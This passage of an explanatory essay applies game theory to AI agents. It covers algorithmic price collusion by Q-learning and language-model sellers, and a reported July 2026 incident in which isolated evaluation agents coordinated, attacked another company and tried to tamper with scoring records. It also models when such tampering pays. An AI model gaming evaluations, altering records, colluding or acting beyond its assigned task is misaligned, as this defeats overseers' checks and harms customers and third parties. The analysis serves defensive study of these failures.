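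In practice, designers estimate the user's values from data. An all-or-nothing reward can turn a small error near the threshold into a large one, and a larger B makes this worse.

### Do trained models maximise their reward?

The main objection to all these calculations is that training may not produce an agent that maximises its reward. Alex Turner made this case in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever led to the actions before it. This does not make reward the agent's goal, and a reward cannot reinforce an action the agent never tries.

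In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so both were best responses. They differed only in situations that never arose in training, which don't affect the expected training reward.

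Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to defend talk of an AI system's preferences. First, the preferences are literally whatever training has reinforced. Second, they only summarise consistent choices, which we can describe as if the system were maximising something. Third, they are a standard that strong systems will come to meet, because inconsistent systems do worse in competition. The second defence is the easiest to accept, but it helps a designer least, since what the system appears to maximise may differ from its training reward. This is one reason to treat an agent's aims as unknown, as Bergemann and colleagues do in their framework.

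Another reply is that training can favour a behaviour without the agent aiming at the reward. Lovén and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of policies, ordinary gradient-based training does not settle on accurate confidence reports if it also rewards acting alone. They assume nothing about how the agent reasons. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Singh and others, in which coding agents often gamed their tasks without writing out an explicit plan to deceive in their reasoning.

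Best-response calculations are most reliable for behaviour that the agent tried often in training and that the reward clearly favoured. They are less reliable for unfamiliar situations and for incentives that the designer adds after training. For example, if the designer announces a penalty of 4 for shortcuts after training, the agent will respond only if it has already learned to avoid penalties of that kind.

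## Predicting what many optimising agents do together

Even if every agent in a group chooses the action that earns it the most reward, the result can be bad for all of them. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows this for two players. With more agents, a designer or regulator also needs to know how large the loss can be and whether the agents' rewards are enough to predict it.

### The price of anarchy

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou compared two roads between the same two places. In the modern version of his example, a wide road always takes one hour, and a narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of all drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so taking it is a best response whatever the other drivers do. In equilibrium everyone takes it and every journey lasts an hour.

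If a fraction x takes the narrow road, the average journey lasts

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

hours. This is lowest at x = ½, where it is 0.75. Half the drivers then spend half an hour on the narrow road, and the rest spend an hour on the wide one, no longer than before. But this is not an equilibrium, because anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1/0.75 = 4/3. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a road network of any size, as long as the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic. The ratio can be much higher when travel time rises more steeply. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, the average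 trip at equilibrium still takes 1 hour, but the lowest possible average is about 0.28 hours, so the ratio is about 3.5.

A toll can remove the loss. In the original example, each extra driver on the narrow road delays the fraction x already there, adding x hours to the others' total travel time. If the toll is worth x hours, a driver's time and toll on the narrow road add up to 2x hours, which equals the wide road's 1 hour at x = ½. To set this toll, a planner must know how traffic affects travel time. Each driver's time and toll still add up to 1 hour, so the drivers gain only if they get the revenue back.

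### Escaping a bad equilibrium

Some games have both good and bad equilibria, and the way agents choose their actions affects which kind they reach. *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms* (Singh and Brown, 2026) studies two agents whose actions have diminishing returns, meaning that an action adds the same or less to the total when the other agent is already contributing. A planner pays each agent what its action adds. Earlier work had shown that every pure-strategy equilibrium then achieves at least half of the best possible total, and that those near this minimum are unstable.

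Suppose guard 1 can watch site A, worth 0.55, or site B, worth 0.45. Guard 2 can watch site A or site C, worth 0.05. Watching a site twice adds nothing. The best arrangement puts guard 1 at B and guard 2 at A, for a total of 1. But putting guard 1 at A and guard 2 at C, for a total of only 0.60, is also an equilibrium, because guard 1 would lose 0.10 by switching alone and guard 2 would lose 0.05.

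Singh and Brown's agents take turns in random order. Each one picks at random among all actions whose payoff is within β of the best response's payoff. With β = 0.08, guard 2 will sometimes try site A. If guard 1 moves next, it earns nothing by staying at A, so it switches to B. Neither guard then leaves its site, because doing so would lower its payoff by at least 0.45.

If the agents settle on a single outcome, its total is more than ½ + β. If they instead keep moving among several outcomes, at least one has a total of more than ½ + β and none has a total of less than ½ − 3β/2. With β = 0.08, these limits are 0.58 and 0.38. More noise rules out more of the poor equilibria but allows worse temporary outcomes. The proof covers only two agents and assumes a planner who sets their payoffs and the rule they follow. Competing firms have no such planner, and what is best for them together can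 be bad for their customers.

### Pricing algorithms that learn high prices

Researchers have measured this problem most thoroughly in simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning algorithms set prices for similar products. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Every period, each algorithm chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous period. It had to estimate 3,375 values, one for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices.

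In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.473 and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.925. Calvano and colleagues measured where profits fell between these two cases:

profit gain = (actual profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit).

The average gain was 85 per cent in the main setting and between 70 and 90 per cent over a wide range of learning settings. When both algorithms settled on the same price in the main setting, the most common price was 1.78. The average gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

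High prices alone do not show that the algorithms have learned to punish price cuts. In a 2008 study, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that simulated firms held back output even when they had no memory and cared only about immediate profit, so they could not have been using future punishment to keep prices high.

Calvano and colleagues therefore tested the trained algorithms directly by forcing one to cut its price for a single period and then letting both follow their learned strategies. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and typically lowered the discounted profit of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

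Calvano and colleagues also compared each algorithm's strategy with the best response to the other's. In about half of the 1,000 sessions, both algorithms were playing best responses at the prices they actually charged. The average shortfall was 0.2 per cent. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory or gave future profits much less weight, most of the extra profit disappeared. These results suggest that the algorithms had learned a form of tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement by punishing price cuts.

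### Slow learning and faulty learning

One objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly to matter. Calvano and colleagues report that, at one typical setting, behaviour took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change per hour, that would take 97 years.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same kind of market. Its neural networks generalise from one price to similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates a single table entry at a time. High prices could emerge within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly price changes. In 36 per cent of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, a firm could usually gain only a few hundredths of a per cent this way. Faster learning weakens the objection, but six years is still a long time for a market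 to stay unchanged.

A deeper objection is that the algorithms keep prices high because they have not learned how to profit from lower ones. Once Q-learning stops experimenting, it may never learn that a different price would earn more. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when algorithms that considered only current profit also updated their estimates for the prices they had not chosen.

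In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this objection on 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learning algorithms. They reproduced the apparent punishment, and the forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then froze one algorithm at a time and calculated an exact best response to it. Since the frozen algorithm reacts only to the last two prices, the problem is a Markov decision process with 225 states.

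The best response earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the strategy the partner had learned. Both algorithms were playing exact best responses in only one of 1,024 pairs. Training five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, reduced the average gain to 10.4 per cent.

The two studies disagree because they test different deviations. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the earlier study tests whether an algorithm could gain by deviating once from its usual price and then returning to its learned strategy. An exact best response can keep changing prices as the other algorithm reacts, so it may be profitable even when a single change loses money. Frick's 36 per cent also refers to one-period deviations, so it does not show whether longer plans would be profitable.

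Other tests cast doubt on deliberate punishment. When the researchers forced one algorithm to raise its price, the other usually cut its own, just as it did after a price cut. A strategy that punishes every departure could still be part of an equilibrium, so this result alone does not rule out collusion. But in 914 pairs, every possible combination of past prices led back to the same long-run pattern, so a return to high prices after a forced cut is weak evidence of a strategy designed to restore cooperation.

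The high prices also depended on the algorithms having trained together. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms from different runs without further learning, the average fell to 0.134. The algorithms had overfitted to their training partners, as had the laser tag agents that did badly with new partners.

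The simulated high prices are well established, but the evidence that they form an equilibrium is much weaker. This matters for prediction because, if they do not, a firm could switch to a better algorithm and profit by breaking the pattern. It also matters for regulation, because bringing in a new competitor or retraining one firm's algorithm may disrupt high prices for a while. However, Calvano and colleagues found that newly matched algorithms partly restored high prices if they kept learning.

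Some evidence comes from real markets. Frick describes a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms but did not change significantly when only one station did. This fits the idea that the algorithms affect each other, but it does not show whether they learned to punish price cuts. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how large a threat self-learning algorithms pose in other markets.

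### Language models as sellers

Language models do not have to learn about markets from scratch, so the objection about slow learning applies less to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language model agents set prices for competing firms. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions, even seemingly harmless ones, changed prices substantially. Further analysis suggested that the agents' attempts to avoid price wars were one cause of the high prices.

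Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing a market. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Lin and colleagues, language model firms chose how much of several products to sell, and came to specialise in different products without communicating directly. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) used this market to test ways of preventing collusion. The paper also describes work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. The customers lose out even though the platforms and sellers have made no agreement.

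More skilful models will not necessarily make markets more competitive. Recent language models can respond almost perfectly to a known opponent in small card games, and a seller with that ability could find profitable price cuts that Q-learning misses. It could also work out how to deter a rival from cutting prices. Whether it cuts its own prices or deters its rival's cuts depends on the rival and on how much each seller values future profit.

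### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and colleagues divided failures among AI agents into three types. Miscoordination occurs when agents with shared goals fail to work together, as when most pairs of ordinary learners in the stag hunt settled on hunting alone. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning. Collusion is cooperation that defeats the purpose of keeping the agents separate or that harms someone outside the group, such as the customers of firms that keep prices high together.

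The type of failure matters because a remedy for one type can cause another. Better communication might help two hunters coordinate, but it might also help two sellers agree on a high price. Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners lowered prices in the simulated markets but made agents worse at playing laser tag together.

### A model of the July 2026 incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents coordinated during an evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them attacked another company. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their work would be scored. They believed the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check.

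*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the decision to attack. A mean field game has so many similar players that each one responds to the group as a whole rather than to individuals. In the model, an agent has an answer that will earn 1 if the scorer accepts it. The agent assigns probability π to the scorer checking how it got the answer and then rejecting it. If the agent does nothing, it expects to earn 1 − π.

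Attacking offers a chance to alter the record of the agent's work. If this succeeds, the agent's expected score rises from 1 − π to 1, a gain of π. But if someone catches the agent, its score falls to 0, a loss of 1 − π. Let r be the attackers' power over the record, measured as the rate at which attacking brings success, and let η be the rate at which an attacker expects to be caught. Attacking can pay only if

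π · r > (1 − π) · η, or equivalently π > η / (η + r).

The power r is the sum of two parts, r = ψ + εaM. The first, ψ, is what one attacker can do to its own record. The second, εaM, is what the group can do, where a is the rate at which attackers find a method that works for everyone, M is the largest size the group reaches, and ε is the weight an agent gives to helping the others.

Suppose η = 1. If r is 1, no agent attacks unless it assigns a probability above 0.5 to a check. Cutting r to 0.25 raises this threshold to 0.8. If nobody can alter the record, the threshold is 1, so an agent that is less than certain of a check never attacks. Graber proves that no agent whose belief is below the threshold attacks, whatever the others do. Some agents above the threshold may attack, but the formula does not determine how many.

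This reverses the result of a simple inspection game, in which a higher chance of a check makes cheating less attractive. Here the agents already have answers that would fail a check, so the more strongly they believe the scorer will check, the more reason they have to tamper with the evidence. Whether the scorer actually checks doesn't affect their decision, only whether the tampering benefits them.

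The model also gives three ways to prevent an attack. An evaluator could convince the agents that there will be no check, but this would defeat the purpose of the evaluation. It could lower r by putting the record beyond the agents' reach. Or it could raise η by making detection more likely and making sure the agents know this. For example, if π is 0.6 and r is 1, η has to be at least 1.5. Only this third method requires the evaluator to estimate how strongly the agents believe in the check and how much power they have.

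### What the model failed to explain

Graber compared the model with METR's data on when each agent attacked. For 32 hours, about 22 per cent of the agents present were attacking. The share then rose to 92 per cent over about 13 hours. The simplest version of the model, in which all agents have the same belief, reproduced the total number of attackers and roughly when the share rose. It could not reproduce the long period in which a steady minority attacked. It also wrongly predicted that attackers later in the incident would tend to be agents with little time left.

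In later versions, Graber let beliefs vary and added the times of six discoveries that had made attacking more useful. These versions fitted the data much better. In them, agents who were nearly certain of a check attacked from the start, others joined as the discoveries raised r, and those who doubted the check stayed out. But no version matched all six features of the data that Graber set out to explain. The best ones predicted that 76 to 84 per cent of the agents present would be attacking at the end, when the actual figure was 92 per cent.

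The model also failed to reproduce the timing of the discoveries. Graber tried making them more frequent as the number of attackers grew, but the timing was still wrong. According to METR, a small number of coordinating agents and those they directed had made the discoveries. Treating all 1,200 agents as interchangeable leaves out this group. Graber suggests combining a few influential players with a large population that responds to them, but leaves such a model to future work.

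A further difficulty for the game-theoretic explanation is that one of the best-fitting versions of the model has no interaction between the agents' decisions. Each agent responds separately to the same public discoveries, so the sudden rise in attacks does not show that agents joined because others had. Graber also inferred the range of beliefs from the attacks, since the published data do not record what each agent believed. The threshold result is sound for the model, but the incident does not yet test it directly.

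### Changing the agents or changing the game

These two approaches can have the same effect, as they do on Pigou's roads. If drivers value other people's time as much as their own, each of them counts x for their own journey on the narrow road and x for the delay they cause others. Half of them then choose the wide road, as they would with the toll. If drivers give other people's time half the weight of their own, the average journey time still falls from 1 to about 0.78.

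But suppose only 20 per cent of drivers are considerate. They spend an hour on the wide road, while everyone else spends 0.8 hours on the narrow one. The considerate drivers lower the average to 0.84 hours but have the longest journeys. If a company repeatedly replaces its slowest agents with copies of its fastest, it will remove the considerate ones and the average will return to 1 hour, whereas a toll that applies to everyone is not vulnerable to this kind of selection.

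The best argument for changing the game is that a designer often doesn't know what the agents want or doesn't control how they are built. A market regulator, for instance, does not train the firms' algorithms. Graber's threshold shows how a rule can work without this knowledge, since making a record impossible to alter removes an agent's reason to attack under almost any belief it might hold. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' paper, proposes institutions for groups of AI agents based on the same idea. Their rules specify who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring a penalty, and how to record and review evidence. The aim is to make following the rules a best response even for an agent with unwanted goals.

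Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this approach on firms run by language models. Graber reports that public rules with active enforcement suppressed collusion, but a prompt telling the models not to collude did not. This is good evidence that enforcement works better than simple instructions. It is weaker evidence about agents whose training has changed their goals, because a prompt is a weak way to change an agent.

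The argument for changing the agents is that rules have limits. Designers cannot foresee every harmful action, and a penalty works only if someone detects the violation and can impose it. Graber cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that rules alone must leave some loss when they cannot cover every situation. The July 2026 incident also shows why an agent's own aims matter. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. An agent that reliably refused such actions would have stayed out regardless of what it believed about the scorer or what it could do to the record.

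A designer who controls the environment should usually start by putting the record of the agents' work out of their reach, because it is easier to check who can alter a record than what a thousand agents will want. But this protection covers only the incentives that the designer has identified. Graber's result applies to agents that attack in order to change the record, and the protection would not stop an agent that had some other reason to attack.
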